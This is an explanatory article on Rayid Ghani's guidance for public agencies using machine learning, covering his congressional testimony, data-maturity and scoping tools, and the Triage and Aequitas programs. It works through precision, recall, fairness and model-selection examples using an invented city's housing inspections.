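# Rayid Ghani's frameworks for public agencies deploying machine learning

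## What does Ghani ask of agencies before they deploy machine learning, and where do his tools fit?

Rayid Ghani is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who builds machine learning systems with governments and nonprofits. Machine learning is software that finds patterns in past records and uses them to make predictions about new cases. His projects include preventing childhood lead poisoning, inspecting rental housing and reaching people who need mental health care. At the University of Chicago, he was founding director of the Center for Data Science and Public Policy and started the Data Science for Social Good fellowship, a summer program in which trainee data scientists work on a problem for a government or charity. He joined Carnegie Mellon's faculty in 2019, according to the university's September 2023 *AI Answers* interview, and still leads the fellowship there.

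Four tools, all built by teams, came out of this work. Two are written guides from Ghani's group. The Data Maturity Framework helps an agency judge whether it is ready for a project, and a scoping guide helps it turn a vague aim into a defined one. The other two are open-source programs. Triage builds and compares predictive models, and Aequitas checks models for bias. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *What is Triage?*, the Chicago center first developed Triage and Carnegie Mellon now maintains it. The code for both programs is in the public archive of Data Science for Social Good, whose programs began at Chicago and now run from Carnegie Mellon.

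### What a risk model does

A risk model scores people, buildings or other entities by how likely an outcome is. Agencies use these scores to decide whom or what to act on first, because they can rarely act on every case.

In an invented city, 150 of the 1,000 rental homes have a serious safety violation, but nobody knows which. The city has enough inspectors for 100 visits a year. If they pick homes at random, they will find about 15 of the 150. The city could instead train a risk model on its past inspection records, use it to score every home, and send inspectors to the 100 with the highest scores. The visit is the intervention, meaning the action an agency takes on the entities it selects.

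Say the inspectors find violations in 60 of those 100 homes. The other 40 are false positives: they ranked high and had nothing wrong. The 90 homes with violations further down the list are false negatives. Two measures describe the result, where k is the number of entities the agency can act on:

- Precision at the top k is the share of the k highest-scored entities that turn out to have the outcome. Here it is 60/100, or 60 percent.
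- Recall at the top k is the share of all entities with the outcome that are among the k highest-scored. Here it is 60/150, or 40 percent.

Even a perfect model could not raise recall above 100/150, or 67 percent, because the city can make only 100 visits. While k stays at 100, precision and recall rise or fall together because both count the same 60 homes. They can trade off when capacity changes. With 200 visits, the city might find 90 violations, which would raise recall to 60 percent but lower precision to 45 percent.

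Inspectors learn the truth only about the homes they visit, so the city can count its 40 fruitless visits but not its 90 missed homes, unless it also inspects some homes at random. In *Equitable Algorithms*, Ghani (2020) described the same problem in lending, where nobody can know whether an applicant the bank turned down would have repaid.

### The argument for accountable deployment

Ghani presented *Equitable Algorithms* as testimony to the artificial intelligence task force of the House Committee on Financial Services on February 12, 2020. He reused much of the text when he testified to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on September 14, 2023. He makes four main claims.

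**1. Policy goals come before models.** In *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement*, Ghani (2023) told senators that organizations too often set out to buy "AI" before they have defined their problem or asked whether AI should be part of the solution. His example was a system that matches unemployed people with training programs. The agency needs to know whether more people find work, whether old disparities persist, and whether the system helps employment counselors do their jobs, and these requirements have little to do with AI.

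The order matters because a model optimizes whatever its developers specify. If they specify the closest match to past decisions, the model also reproduces the bias in those decisions, and Ghani holds the people who set that target responsible. In the invented city, past records show only the violations that inspectors found. If inspectors rarely visited one neighborhood, a model that fits the records well may keep sending them to the others.

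**2. People choose which errors to accept.** Someone has to define what the system optimizes, which mistakes are worse, and by how much. Ghani points out that loan officers already make such judgments, but without stating them, and that the judgments vary widely between officers. Building a model requires making them explicit. He told both committees that too often the developer makes these choices by default, and that policymakers and the community the system will affect should share in them.

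Ghani's rule of thumb is that agencies should look first at false positives when an intervention is punitive, such as denying a loan, because the harm comes from acting on someone in error. When it is assistive, they should look first at false negatives, because the harm comes from passing over someone in need. Other measures may serve better if an agency can reach only a small fraction of those in need. In one punitive case, Michigan's automated system for unemployment insurance claims falsely accused 40,000 people, with an error rate of 93 percent, according to the National Academies' *Strategies for Integrating AI into State and Local Government Decision Making* (2025), guidance that Ghani co-wrote.

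The rule is hard to apply when an intervention is both assistive and punitive. A housing inspection, for example, helps the tenant but may cost the landlord a fine, so the city has to decide whose harm matters more before it can use the rule. Ghani concedes that people will struggle to agree on this in the abstract, and suggests showing them preliminary results under different choices so that they can see the trade-offs. That seems sensible, but it doesn't settle what the city should do if tenants and landlords still disagree.

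**3. The agency judges the whole system.** Ghani defines the system as the model, the decisions staff make with its output, and the effects of the intervention. Even a perfectly fair model can lead to unfair results if staff act on its recommendations in a biased way, or if the intervention works better for some people than for others. In his hypothetical example, a model identifies people at risk of diabetes for a preventive treatment. If the treatment works much better for people with a certain genetic background, the program may widen disparities in diabetes even though the model is unbiased.

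As an example of the reverse, Ghani cited preliminary work with the Los Angeles City Attorney's office, in which his team found that a tailored intervention could offset disparities from a potentially biased model. Precision and recall are therefore only part of the evidence. If nobody follows up on the violations, the invented city could reach 60 percent precision without making any home safer.

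**4. Agencies should define fairness and test for it before and after launch.** Ghani gave the House task force five possible definitions of a fair lending system and noted that they can't all hold at once. One compares races by the share of denied applicants who were wrongly denied. Another compares them by how likely applicants who deserved a loan were to be denied.

The invented city shows how such definitions come apart. Suppose 90 of its 150 violations are on the north side and 60 on the south side, and that the top 100 contains 80 northern homes and 20 southern ones:

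| | North side | South side |
|---|---|---|
| Homes in the top 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Violations found | 48 | 12 |
| All violations | 90 | 60 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| Recall | 53% | 20% |

A tenant in a dangerous home on the south side is much less likely to see an inspector, but a city that compares only precision will conclude that the model treats both sides alike. The city has to decide which comparison matters before it can test the model for fairness.

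Ghani wants agencies to run a trial before deployment to show that the system achieves the outcomes they set at the start, and then to monitor the model and the human decisions together for as long as the system runs. He rejects leaving race or gender out of the data as a way to make a system fair, since other variables often correlate closely with them. An agency that has never recorded race may have to start recording it to test for disparities. This would reduce residents' privacy, and some will reasonably object.

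### What he asked Congress to require

In 2020 Ghani wanted existing regulators, such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Food and Drug Administration, to oversee AI-assisted decisions in their own fields, rather than have one new federal AI agency do it. These regulators typically restrict the inputs to a decision, for example by forbidding lenders to use race, but he asked for rules about outcomes. Before deploying a system, organizations would publish how they built and tested it, what they designed it to optimize, and which people it works for or fails. Regulators would also set standards for comparing a system with the human process already in use, and for explanations that let people contest a decision. He also wanted rules on when a system should "expire" and how its owner could renew it.

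By 2023 Ghani had shifted his attention to purchasing. Agencies buy many of their AI systems from vendors and consultants, so their leverage is in the contract. He asked agencies to buy systems for specific uses and to share common templates for requests for proposals, the documents in which an agency invites bids. He admitted that these two recommendations might look contradictory, but they are compatible because the template sets the questions every vendor must answer, and the agency can judge the answers by the intended use.

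Some of his advice to senators was ordinary business caution. He warned against unnecessarily long contracts, systems that cannot export their data, hidden costs of scaling, and performance measures like uptime that don't measure whether a program works. He also asked for procurement staff to be trained, with universities helping at first and agencies building their own expertise later. He has a stake in that plan as a professor who runs such partnerships, though few agencies could do the work alone at the start.

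Neither testimony sets a minimum length for the trial or a threshold that a system must pass. Ghani would leave both to be decided for each use, which is consistent with his first claim but would let a hurried agency choose a short trial or a low threshold.

### What has changed since 2023

The National Academies guidance, published in July 2025, is for state and local officials. Ghani wrote it with Linda Langston, Nathan McNeese and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, and all four share responsibility for the content, so not every line is necessarily his own view. Ghani had asked Congress for requirements, but the guidance describes what agencies can do, and its terms of reference ruled out recommendations.

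The National Academies guidance keeps much of the earlier argument. It tells agencies to evaluate the whole system, not only the model. It suggests pilots before purchase, or a "shadow" period in which the AI runs alongside the existing human process so the agency can compare the two. It proposes that contracts include access to documentation, outside audits, provisions for when a system fails or causes harm, and limits on what the vendor may do with the agency's data.

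Generative AI, which produces text and other content on request, is harder to reconcile with the first claim. In 2023 Ghani asked agencies to buy systems for specific uses rather than generic ones. Two years later, a National Academies publication listed general-purpose tools as one of the two main types that state and local governments were adopting, and included Pennsylvania's use of ChatGPT among its examples. It advises agencies to use AI for well-defined problems but "also to explore new possibilities", which is a looser standard than Ghani gave the Senate. It recommends light checks for low-risk tools and much closer human oversight for high-risk ones. Because generative tools can produce inaccurate output, it also recommends that agency policies require careful review of the output before anyone uses it.

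The goal-first rule persists, though. At a webinar on the guidance, Venkatasubramanian told agencies not to start by asking how they can bring AI to a problem (Frueh, 2025, *Improving How State and Local Governments Use AI*).

The common templates now exist, although agencies can still buy systems without using them. They came from the GovAI Coalition rather than Congress. The city of San José founded the coalition in November 2023, two months after the Senate hearing, because it had trouble getting vendors to disclose their training data and accuracy. By September 2025, Frueh reports, more than 850 agencies had joined, and members had used their collective leverage to press vendors and had written shared templates for policies and contracts.

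The 2025 guidance appears to be Ghani's latest detailed statement on government purchasing. His other recent statements cover broader topics. In April 2025 he told *The Atlantic* that nobody would seriously credit recent AI breakthroughs to a country without research universities on the American scale, according to remarks reproduced in ExpertFile's *Rayid Ghani*. The article was about federal cuts to science, which are also relevant to his plan for universities to help agencies get started. In a broadcast interview in February 2026 he discussed AI literacy, jobs, democracy and fake images, according to White House Chronicle's *Increasing the use of AI/machine learning/data science for social good* (2026).

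### Which tool serves which claim

The National Academies paper still refers agencies to the scoping guide and lists Aequitas beside two other bias toolkits as a starting point for audits. Triage and Aequitas are tools for predictive models, so they are less useful to an agency buying a chatbot. None of the four tools can replace the trial before launch, because only a trial can show whether the inspections make homes safer. Each tool fits one claim more closely than it fits the others.

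| Tool | Claim it mainly serves | How |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping guide | Policy goals come before models | The team states a measurable goal and the available actions before it chooses an analysis |
| Triage | People choose which errors to accept | The team compares candidate models on the measure it has picked, such as precision at the top k |
| Data Maturity Framework | The agency judges the whole system | The agency checks its data, and whether its leaders and staff can act on the results |
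| Aequitas | Fairness needs a definition, and tests before and after launch | The team compares a model's errors across groups such as race, sex or age |

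## How does an agency decide whether it is ready and what to build?

Before a city trains a risk model to rank rental homes for inspection, it may find that its inspection records are on paper or that its inspectors ignore any list they didn't draw up themselves. The Data Maturity Framework covers such problems, and an agency uses the scoping guide once it has dealt with them.

### The Data Maturity Framework

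The University of Chicago's Center for Data Science and Public Policy published the Data Maturity Framework in April 2016. Lauren Haynes wrote in *Introducing the Data Maturity Framework* that staff had talked with hundreds of organizations and kept asking them the same questions. The staff turned those questions into a tool that governments and nonprofits could use to evaluate themselves.

The framework covers problem definition, data and technology readiness, and organizational readiness. Data Science for Social Good's workshop page, *Data Maturity Framework*, lists the framework's parts as a questionnaire and two matrices, one for each kind of readiness. Problem definition has no matrix, but the scoping guide covers most of it.

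Data readiness means that an agency's data are relevant, sufficient, accessible and good enough for a given problem. Organizational readiness means that leaders, staff and other stakeholders support the project and can act on its results. An agency can easily have one without the other. The invented city might have ten years of clean inspection records but a chief inspector who refuses to change the schedule.

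The center asked organizations to enter each problem separately, according to The Living Library's *Data Maturity Framework*. Haynes says this is because different types of problem require different levels of maturity, and many organizations neither need nor want machine learning. Suppose the city also hopes to predict which tenants will face eviction. The courts hold the eviction records, and the city has no program to offer the tenants it identifies. Because the city is ready to rank homes but not to predict evictions, a single rating would misrepresent its readiness for both.

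The center also planned to pool the responses into a benchmarking report once enough organizations had taken part, but it is unclear whether that report ever appeared. A benchmark would only show an agency how it compares with others. Testing whether high ratings predict successful projects would require following the projects afterwards. Haynes bases the framework on her team's experience, which is a sensible place to start but doesn't establish whether the ratings predict success.

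### Assessments of a whole organization

The British government's *Data Maturity Assessment for Government* rates an organization rather than a problem. The Central Digital and Data Office launched it in March 2023 with a blog post, *strengthening outcomes for the public through better data maturity*, and the government updated it in July 2026. The assessment covers ten topics, such as data skills, systems and ethics, and six themes that cut across them, such as leadership and culture. Each row describes five levels of maturity, from "Beginning" to "Mastering". The result is a grid of strengths and weaknesses, with no single score.

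One row covers access to data. At the lowest level, an organization makes data available by default "only to a single specialist person or team". At the highest level, all users "can access data they need when they need it, without specialist support".

A housing department could score at the top of that row without any record of which homes have children in them. Another department, where one analyst controls a well-kept table of inspections, would score at the bottom but might be ready to rank homes next month. The British assessment suits a leader deciding where to invest across an organization, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to start a particular project.

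The assessment is based on the work of Data Orchard, a British social enterprise, not on the Chicago framework. Data Orchard's *Data maturity framework* quotes the government as saying it chose to adapt Data Orchard's version. The government kept the five stages and dropped analysis, one of the seven themes, according to Data Orchard's *Our Data Maturity Framework has been embraced by UK Government*.

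When data.org, a nonprofit that promotes data science for social causes, launched its own assessment, it acknowledged the Chicago center, Data Orchard and IBM among the groups that had already worked on data maturity. Its launch post, *Building with and for the Community*, doesn't specify what data.org took from any of them.

### The trouble with rating yourself

All three tools rely on people to rate their own workplace, so the result may depend on who fills in the form. A director may believe that inspectors will act on a model's scores when the inspectors don't plan to. An agency that wants outside help also has a reason to rate itself generously, and Haynes suggested using the framework to think about partnerships with her center.

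Data.org's survey is too short for users to inspect their databases as they answer. Users answered questions on ten areas in 12 to 13 minutes, according to Route Fifty's *What's your data maturity?* (2022). The current version has a separate score for AI and still takes just over 12 minutes, according to data.org's *About the Assessment*. The British assessment is more demanding, because departments have to gather evidence and score up to 97 rows. But each organization chooses how thorough to be, so two departments with the same rating may have done very different amounts of work.

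An outsider can help an agency judge whether it is ready. In one assessment for US states, Georgetown University's Beeck Center evaluates evidence that the states submit, according to Government Technology. DataKind, which sends volunteer data scientists to nonprofits, has its volunteers question an organization on a call. They ask, for example, how it monitors the quality of its data and whether its leaders use data to make decisions. Unlike a form, a call lets the volunteers follow up on vague answers.

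Even if the ratings were better checked, they might not measure the right things. UK Data Service's *organisational data maturity* reports that, of seven themes, culture had the strongest correlations and tools the weakest. These figures compare ratings with other ratings, and someone who thinks well of their organization may rate everything highly. The correlations can't show whether mature organizations' projects go better, so they aren't enough reason for agencies to fix their culture first.

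### The four steps of scoping

Data Science for Social Good's scoping guide, *Scoping Data (for Social Good) Projects*, draws on more than 100 projects by the Chicago center and the fellowship. A team following the guide defines a goal, lists the actions the project could inform, finds the data, and then chooses the analysis. Haynes and her colleague Joe Walsh also taught this method in a Data Science for Social Good workshop, *Scoping Data Science Projects*.

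**Goals.** Agencies tend to start with a broad goal, like improving education, and the team has to narrow it to something measurable. The guide's example is a US presidential campaign, which should maximize its probability of winning at least 270 electoral votes. A candidate can win the most votes nationally and still lose the election, and winning 500 electoral votes brings no better result than winning 270.

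This narrowing often exposes a policy choice. School districts typically ask which students are unlikely to graduate on time. If a district only wants a higher graduation rate, it may do best to help students who are nearly on track, because they probably need less support. If it cares most about the students furthest behind, or about the gap between the top and bottom quarters, it should choose different students. Data scientists can show what each goal would imply, but the district has to pick one.

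**Actions** are the interventions, which the team describes by stating who carries them out, on whom, and how often. The guide advises starting with actions the agency already takes, because staff know how to do them. It also suggests breaking a broad action into parts. A school might have an online program with room for 90 percent of students, a short course for 50 percent and an intensive one for 10 percent. Each program has its own k, the share of students it can take, so a model that selects students well for the intensive program may be mediocre for the short course.

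**Data** come third, after the goal and the actions, because a team that starts with the data it happens to have may produce an analysis that nobody can act on or that has little to do with the agency's goal. Once the team knows the action, it can also tell what data it needs. For example, monthly totals by neighborhood are too coarse if staff choose individual people every day.

The team then examines each source to find out how far back the records go, how the agency collected them and whether new entries overwrite old ones. Overwriting can ruin a project because a fair test of a model on past years requires knowing what the agency knew at the time. If a city replaces the owner's name each time a home is sold, nobody can later reconstruct what the city knew in 2019.

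The guide lists five kinds of analysis: description, detection, prediction, optimization and behavior change. Many projects need more than one. To get out the vote, a campaign would predict how likely each voter is to support its candidate and how likely they are to vote. Someone with a 90 percent chance of support and a 20 percent chance of voting is a good target. If that person's chance of voting were 95 percent, they wouldn't need a call. Calling someone with a 10 percent chance of support and a 20 percent chance of voting might produce a vote for the opponent.

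These predictions can't show whether a call or a visit would get a likely supporter to vote. The campaign needs an experiment for that, which is why the guide treats behavior change as a separate analysis. The guide also advises validating every analysis twice, first on historical data and then in a field trial.

Alongside the four steps, the team considers privacy, transparency, discrimination and accountability. A later version of the guide's worksheet, the World Bank's *Data Science Project Scoping Worksheet*, makes these questions more specific. GobLab UAI, a government innovation lab at Adolfo Ibáñez University in Chile, extended the worksheet with Carnegie Mellon. Users name the groups for whom they want equitable outcomes and the people responsible for each ethical issue. They also consider whether the country's whole population would accept the project if it knew about it. For the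 field trial, they specify the population, duration and baseline, and plan to measure the effects on different groups.

The World Bank's *Tools & Materials* recommends the guide and describes it as field tested over hundreds of projects. This is encouraging, but it isn't a comparison of projects that did and didn't use the guide.

### How one goal changed twice

The guide's best example is a project with the Chicago Department of Public Health, which wanted to make its lead hazard inspections more effective. The department's aim was to keep children from being poisoned. The obvious approach, finding homes with lead hazards, would only partly serve that aim, because fixing a home does little to protect children if none are likely to live there.

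The second version of the goal was therefore to maximize the number of inspections that find hazards in homes with an at-risk child before the child is exposed. In the final version, the team would identify children at high risk of future lead poisoning and target interventions at their homes.

Three invented homes show how much this matters. Assume for simplicity that the chance of a hazard doesn't depend on whether a child lives there:

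| | Home A | Home B | Home C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a lead hazard | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| Chance that an at-risk child lives there | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of both | 4.5% | 54% | 45% |
| Child's chance of future lead poisoning | No known child | 5% | 15% |

The inspector goes to Home A under the first goal, Home B under the second, and Home C under the third, perhaps because the child in Home C is a baby about to start crawling, while the child in Home B is five. A model could do an excellent job on the first goal and send inspectors to a long list of homes like A.

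The change also affects what the model scores and what data it needs. For the first goal, the model scores homes, and past inspection results might be enough. For the second, it needs information on who lives where. For the third, it scores children, and the team needs records of which children were poisoned and when. A health department could be ready for the first goal but not for the third. The guide treats readiness as a filter to apply before scoping, but an agency should check it again whenever the goal changes.

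Even with the third goal, an accurate prediction may not lead to the right action. A child may be exposed to lead at a relative's apartment, and then inspectors will find nothing in the child's own home.

### Finding violations or preventing them

Ghani's colleagues faced a similar problem in projects on waste disposal with the US Environmental Protection Agency and New York State, and on housing code violations with Cincinnati. Inspection agencies usually want to visit the places most likely to have violations. This raises the hit rate, or precision at the top k. But an agency that can't inspect every building also needs to deter violations in the buildings it doesn't visit.

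The invented city has 150 violations and does 100 inspections a year. Inspecting the 100 highest-scored homes uncovers 60 violations. If the owners fix all 60 and 60 new ones appear elsewhere, the city still has 150 at the end of the year.

Now suppose the city visits only the top 70 homes, where it finds 45 violations, and 30 chosen at random from the rest, where it finds 3. Its hit rate falls from 60 to 48 percent. But if landlords who once felt safe from inspection now worry about a surprise visit, and only 30 new violations appear, the city ends the year with 132 violations and safer housing, despite the lower hit rate.

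Past inspection records alone are unlikely to show whether landlords would react that way. The city could try the two schedules in different neighborhoods and use random inspections to estimate the total number of violations under each, including undetected ones. An agency that writes "raise the hit rate" as the goal on its worksheet would probably not think to run that trial.

### Who decides, and who can say no

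The guide leaves these choices to policymakers, with little advice on who else should take part. On the extended worksheet, users list the departments and outside organizations they need. The typical participants are analysts and the owners of the data, the IT systems and the problem. Frontline workers and the people affected appear under transparency, among those who should know about the project. This is a weaker role than Ghani proposed when he told Congress that the community should help choose which errors to accept.

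The guide is also vague about how a project gets rejected. An agency can fail the initial filters, and an analysis that informs no action usually shouldn't be a priority. But the worksheet has no space to record a decision not to build, or who can make it.

In *The Situate AI Guidebook* (2024), Kawakami, Coston and colleagues offer a more detailed process for making this decision. They developed it over eight months with 32 people, including agency leaders, developers, frontline workers and community advocates. Of its 132 questions, 52 concern goals and intended use and only 18 concern data and modeling, so it too focuses more on the problem than on the model.

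A facilitator chooses the topics, invites people from different parts of the agency and runs a workshop. The facilitator then writes a report that gives a recommendation, the reasons for it, the main counter-arguments and any follow-up tasks, and the agency publishes the report. The researchers first wanted everyone to agree before a project could proceed, but dropped this condition after participants called it impractical.

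Attendance at the meetings was contentious. One frontline worker wanted to make it compulsory, because busy staff would otherwise skip the meetings and the volunteers might not be representative. The same worker suggested that frontline staff first meet on their own and then bring written concerns to the larger group, because many would find it daunting to object in front of managers. The Chicago guide has nothing comparable.

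At one agency, leaders wanted a model to find fraud where nobody yet suspected any, and the developer realized that it would generate more referrals than staff could investigate. A team using the Chicago guide would probably notice this problem at the second step, when it described the action and who would carry it out. The guidebook includes a more direct question: if the tool worked perfectly, what new problems would it create elsewhere? Noticing the problem doesn't give a developer the authority to refuse, but a written counter-argument in a public report would at least make the problem harder for leaders to ignore. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), a critique of AI ethics toolkits, recommends going further and helping practitioners make their case to leadership, including for more time and resources.

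The guidebook is for staff inside an agency, and Kawakami and colleagues leave direct participation by community members to a future version. Advocates told them that community members should be paid for their time and hear what came of the discussion, which agencies often neglect. The researchers do not yet know how well the process works in practice. The tool's website, *Situate AI Guidebook*, labels it a work in progress.

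There is some evidence that agencies need a process like this. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) examined 91 cases from a public incident database in which organizations dropped an AI system, 85 percent of them only after deployment. The database mostly covers deployed systems that caused controversy, so the share among all abandoned projects is probably much lower. The researchers also surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 12 abandoned projects. Many of these ended before deployment, more often because of technical difficulties, resources or organizational priorities than ethics. Most respondents had no formal process for deciding whether to build. The sample is small, but it supports the Chicago team's view that readiness depends on more than data.

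In two of the cases, the developers couldn't measure the outcome. One team wanted to identify high-risk labor operations in fishing and stopped while it was still defining the problem. The developers of an algorithm to predict criminality abandoned it only after building it. The guide's requirement for a measurable goal should help an agency stop early, if someone is willing to enforce it.

Many organizations in the survey expected to return to projects they had dropped, so stopping may not be permanent. Chappidi and Singh want toolkits to encourage organizations to write down what would have to change before they resume a project. The fishing team, for example, would first need a close partnership with frontline organizations.

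## How does Triage build, choose and audit a model?

Suppose the invented city has decided to look for rental homes with serious safety violations and can still make 100 inspections a year. To build a risk model that helps choose which homes to inspect, its analysts must make dozens of choices, such as which algorithm to use and how many years of records to include. If they trained only one model, they wouldn't know whether other choices would have worked better. With Triage, they list the options in a configuration file. The program then builds a model for every combination, tests each one on past years and stores the results in a database.

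### Turning records into something a model can use

Data Science for Social Good (DSSG) documents Triage in online guides. Analysts start with two database queries, one for the cohort and one for the label.

In Triage, the cohort is the set of homes the model scores on a given date, called the as-of date. This date represents the day the city would draw up its inspection list. DSSG's *Using triage for a Project* suggests that a housing project include only homes that exist and have occupants on that date. Triage reruns the cohort query for each as-of date, so a home demolished in 2023 is in the 2022 cohort but not the 2024 one.

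The label is the recorded outcome the model learns to predict, over a stated period. In this example, the label is whether inspectors found a serious violation in the 12 months after the as-of date. The city could instead count violations of any kind, or require that a certain share of a building's units have violations. DSSG recommends trying several definitions, because the choice can greatly change which buildings reach the top of the list and how different groups fare.

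Most homes get no inspection in a given year, so they have no label. By default, Triage leaves these homes out of training. Analysts can change one setting to count them as having no violation. DSSG's *Cohort and Label Deep Dive* recommends this for outcomes like jail bookings, where no record means nothing happened. For housing it would be a mistake, because the model would learn that the neighborhoods inspectors never visit are safe.

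Missing labels also complicate testing. If 40 of the top 100 homes have no label, Triage calculates precision on the other 60, according to DSSG's *Experiment Algorithm Deep Dive*. If 36 of those 60 had violations, Triage would report 60 percent, but the true figure for all 100 could be from 36 to 76 percent, depending on how many of the 40 unvisited homes had violations. Triage does record how many of the top homes had labels, so an analyst can see how much evidence supports a score.

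Features are the facts the model uses to make its prediction. In Triage they summarize past events over an interval, such as the number of inspections a home failed in the last year, the last five years or all the years on record. The number of features grows quickly. In the food-inspection tutorial, DSSG's *Triage*, one count over five intervals makes five features, and a risk rating with four possible values makes another 20.

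The analysts also choose how to fill in each missing value. A home with no inspections on record has a true count of zero, but a home with no recorded age still has an age, so Triage can add a column that marks the filled-in age as a guess. Triage can't summarize records by their most recent value, so analysts who want to use a home's current owner have to work out who that was on each date themselves.

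### Keeping the future out of the past

A model can look excellent in tests because information from the future has leaked into its training data. Say an inspector visits a home on December 20, 2022, and the office enters the result on January 15, 2023. A list drawn up on January 1 could not have used that result, so a fair test can't use it either.

Every source of features needs a knowledge date, the date on which the agency learned the fact, as well as any date on which the event happened. Triage builds features only from rows with a knowledge date before the as-of date. If analysts fill a missing value with an average, Triage calculates the average from that as-of date's rows, not from later years.

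Triage can't check whether the knowledge dates are right, though. The food-inspection tutorial uses the inspection date as the knowledge date, which is safe only if the office records results immediately. If a city with a three-week backlog copied the tutorial, it would leak three weeks of results into every test. Analysts write the label query themselves, so they need to watch for the same problem there.

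The way analysts split the data can also cause leakage. In ordinary cross-validation, they divide the records at random, train on most of them and test on the rest. A model might then train on 2024 and be "tested" on 2022. Triage instead uses temporal cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on the past and scores it on a later period. With yearly lists, the city's first three splits might be:

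| Latest as-of date in training | Training labels end | As-of date of the test list | Test labels cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2021 | December 31, 2021 | January 1, 2022 | 2022 |
| January 1, 2022 | December 31, 2022 | January 1, 2023 | 2023 |
| January 1, 2023 | December 31, 2023 | January 1, 2024 | 2024 |

The training dates stop a year before the test date because each label takes a year to complete. On January 1, 2022, the city knows what inspectors found in 2021 but not what they will find in 2022. A fourth split tests on 2025.

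The analysts set how often to retrain and how much history to use. More history means more examples, but DSSG notes that a model trained only on recent data may do better if patterns have changed a lot. The analysts can list several lengths of history and have Triage try them all.

### Hundreds of models from one file

The analysts also list the algorithms to try and the settings for each. A sample list in DSSG's project guide has 6 versions of logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to get a probability, and 54 versions of a decision tree, which sorts homes by a series of yes-or-no questions.

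Each of these 60 versions is a model group, meaning one algorithm with fixed settings and features, trained from scratch at several dates. Each trained instance is a model, so four splits produce 240 models. If the city has five sets of features and also tests the effect of dropping each set in turn, it will have 360 model groups and 1,440 models.

A very simple baseline, such as ranking homes by their number of past violations, is worth including. Triage accepts custom methods like this alongside the standard algorithms. If none of the 360 model groups beats this ranking, which a clerk could produce in a spreadsheet, the city doesn't need machine learning.

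Triage then scores every model on the metrics the analysts listed. The city would choose precision and recall at the top 100, because it can make 100 visits. A decision tree with few questions might give 300 homes the same top score, so the list's precision would depend on which 100 the city picked. Triage therefore reports the best and worst possible results and, if they differ by more than a small margin, the average of 30 random orderings, as DSSG's evaluation code shows. A wide gap means the model barely ranks the homes the city would visit.

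### How Audition narrows the field

Audition is Triage's module for choosing among model groups. It applies coarse filters first, then more complex selection rules, according to DSSG's *Intro to Audition*.

Triage uses two filters to eliminate model groups. One drops any group that falls too far behind the best one, and the other drops any that falls below a minimum value. Either filter eliminates a group that fails in even one period, however well it did in the others.

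The analysts then choose from eight selection rules:

| Rule | Which model group it picks |
|---|---|
| Best current value | The one with the best score in the latest period |
| Best average value | The one with the best average score so far |
| Lowest metric variance | The one whose score has varied least |
| Most frequent best distance | The one most often within a set distance of the best |
| Best average of two metrics | The one with the best weighted average of, say, precision and recall |
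| Variance-penalized average | The one with the best average after a deduction for instability |
| Recency-weighted average | The one with the best average when later periods count for more |
| Random model group | Any, as a baseline for the other rules |

The documentation page, DSSG's *Selection Rules*, has the descriptions of the variance-penalized and recency-weighted rules the wrong way round. DSSG's source code shows what each one calculates. The variance-penalized score is:

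average − penalty × (standard deviation − lowest standard deviation of any model group)

The steadiest model group therefore receives no penalty. For the recency-weighted rule, the analysts choose how many times more weight the latest period gets than the first, and whether the weights increase linearly or exponentially.

Some of these rules can select a poor model group when used alone. The lowest-variance rule doesn't account for how good the scores are, so it would select a model group that scores 10 percent every year over one that moves between 50 and 60 percent. The filters should remove the weaker group before the rule is applied.

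Audition compares the rules by their regret, which is how much worse the chosen model group did in the next period than the best one available. For each past period, it applies each rule using only the results available by then and checks how the chosen group did in the following period. DSSG's code deletes the later data before the rule runs, so a badly written rule can't use it by accident.

### A worked choice

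Suppose the city has three model groups with these results for precision at the top 100:

| Model group | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

The analysts compare two rules, best current value and best average value:

| Choosing after | Best current value picks | Regret | Best average value picks | Regret |
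|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A | 0 | A | 0 |
| 2023 | A | 0.05 | A | 0.05 |
| 2024 | B | 0.13 | A | 0.05 |
| Mean | | 0.06 | | 0.033 |

After 2024, the current-value rule picks B because B performed best that year. B then falls to 0.42 while C rises to 0.55, for a regret of 0.13. The average-value rule stays with A, for a regret of 0.05. Over the three choices, the current-value rule would have led the city to miss about six more violations a year than if it had always used the best model group. The average-value rule would have led it to miss about three more.

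This slightly favors the average-value rule, but the whole difference comes from one of only three choices. Regret also measures only the distance from the best model group available. If every available group were terrible, a rule could have no regret and still pick a model that sends inspectors to the wrong homes.

The decision that matters is for 2026, and nobody can calculate its regret yet. The current-value rule picks C and the average-value rule picks A. Even if the weights rise linearly from 2022 to 2025, so that 2025 counts five times as much as 2022, A still leads C by 0.507 to 0.493.

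Suppose the analysts had first set a minimum of 0.45 in every period. B would have failed in 2022 and 2025, and C would have failed in 2023 by 0.01. Only A would have been left, so all eight rules, including the random one, would have picked it, and they would all have had the same regret. With a minimum of 0.44, C would also have passed, and the choice of rule would have mattered again.

The filter can therefore settle the choice before any rule runs. It also uses results from all the periods at once, while the rules have to choose without seeing later results. DSSG's introduction suggests tightening the filters if too many model groups remain, which is practical with hundreds of them. But an analyst who keeps adjusting the minimum until one group is left has chosen it by hand, perhaps without noticing. The minimum is a policy choice about how bad a year the city can tolerate, and the city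 would do better to set it before anyone sees the results.

### Checking the finalists

In a real project, Audition usually leaves a handful of model groups. Triage's postmodeling tools help analysts choose one or decide to combine several.

The analysts can compare the models' lists, because two models with the same precision may select largely different homes, and the city may care which ones it inspects. They can also check calibration, for example whether about 30 percent of the homes with a predicted risk of 30 percent turn out to have violations. Another tool trains a decision tree on the model's mistakes to find where they cluster. It might show that most false positives are in large buildings with new owners.

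Feature importances show which facts the model relies on most, and they can expose leakage that the knowledge dates did not prevent. If the strongest predictor of a violation is the number of repair orders, someone should check whether the office backdates repair orders to the day of the inspection.

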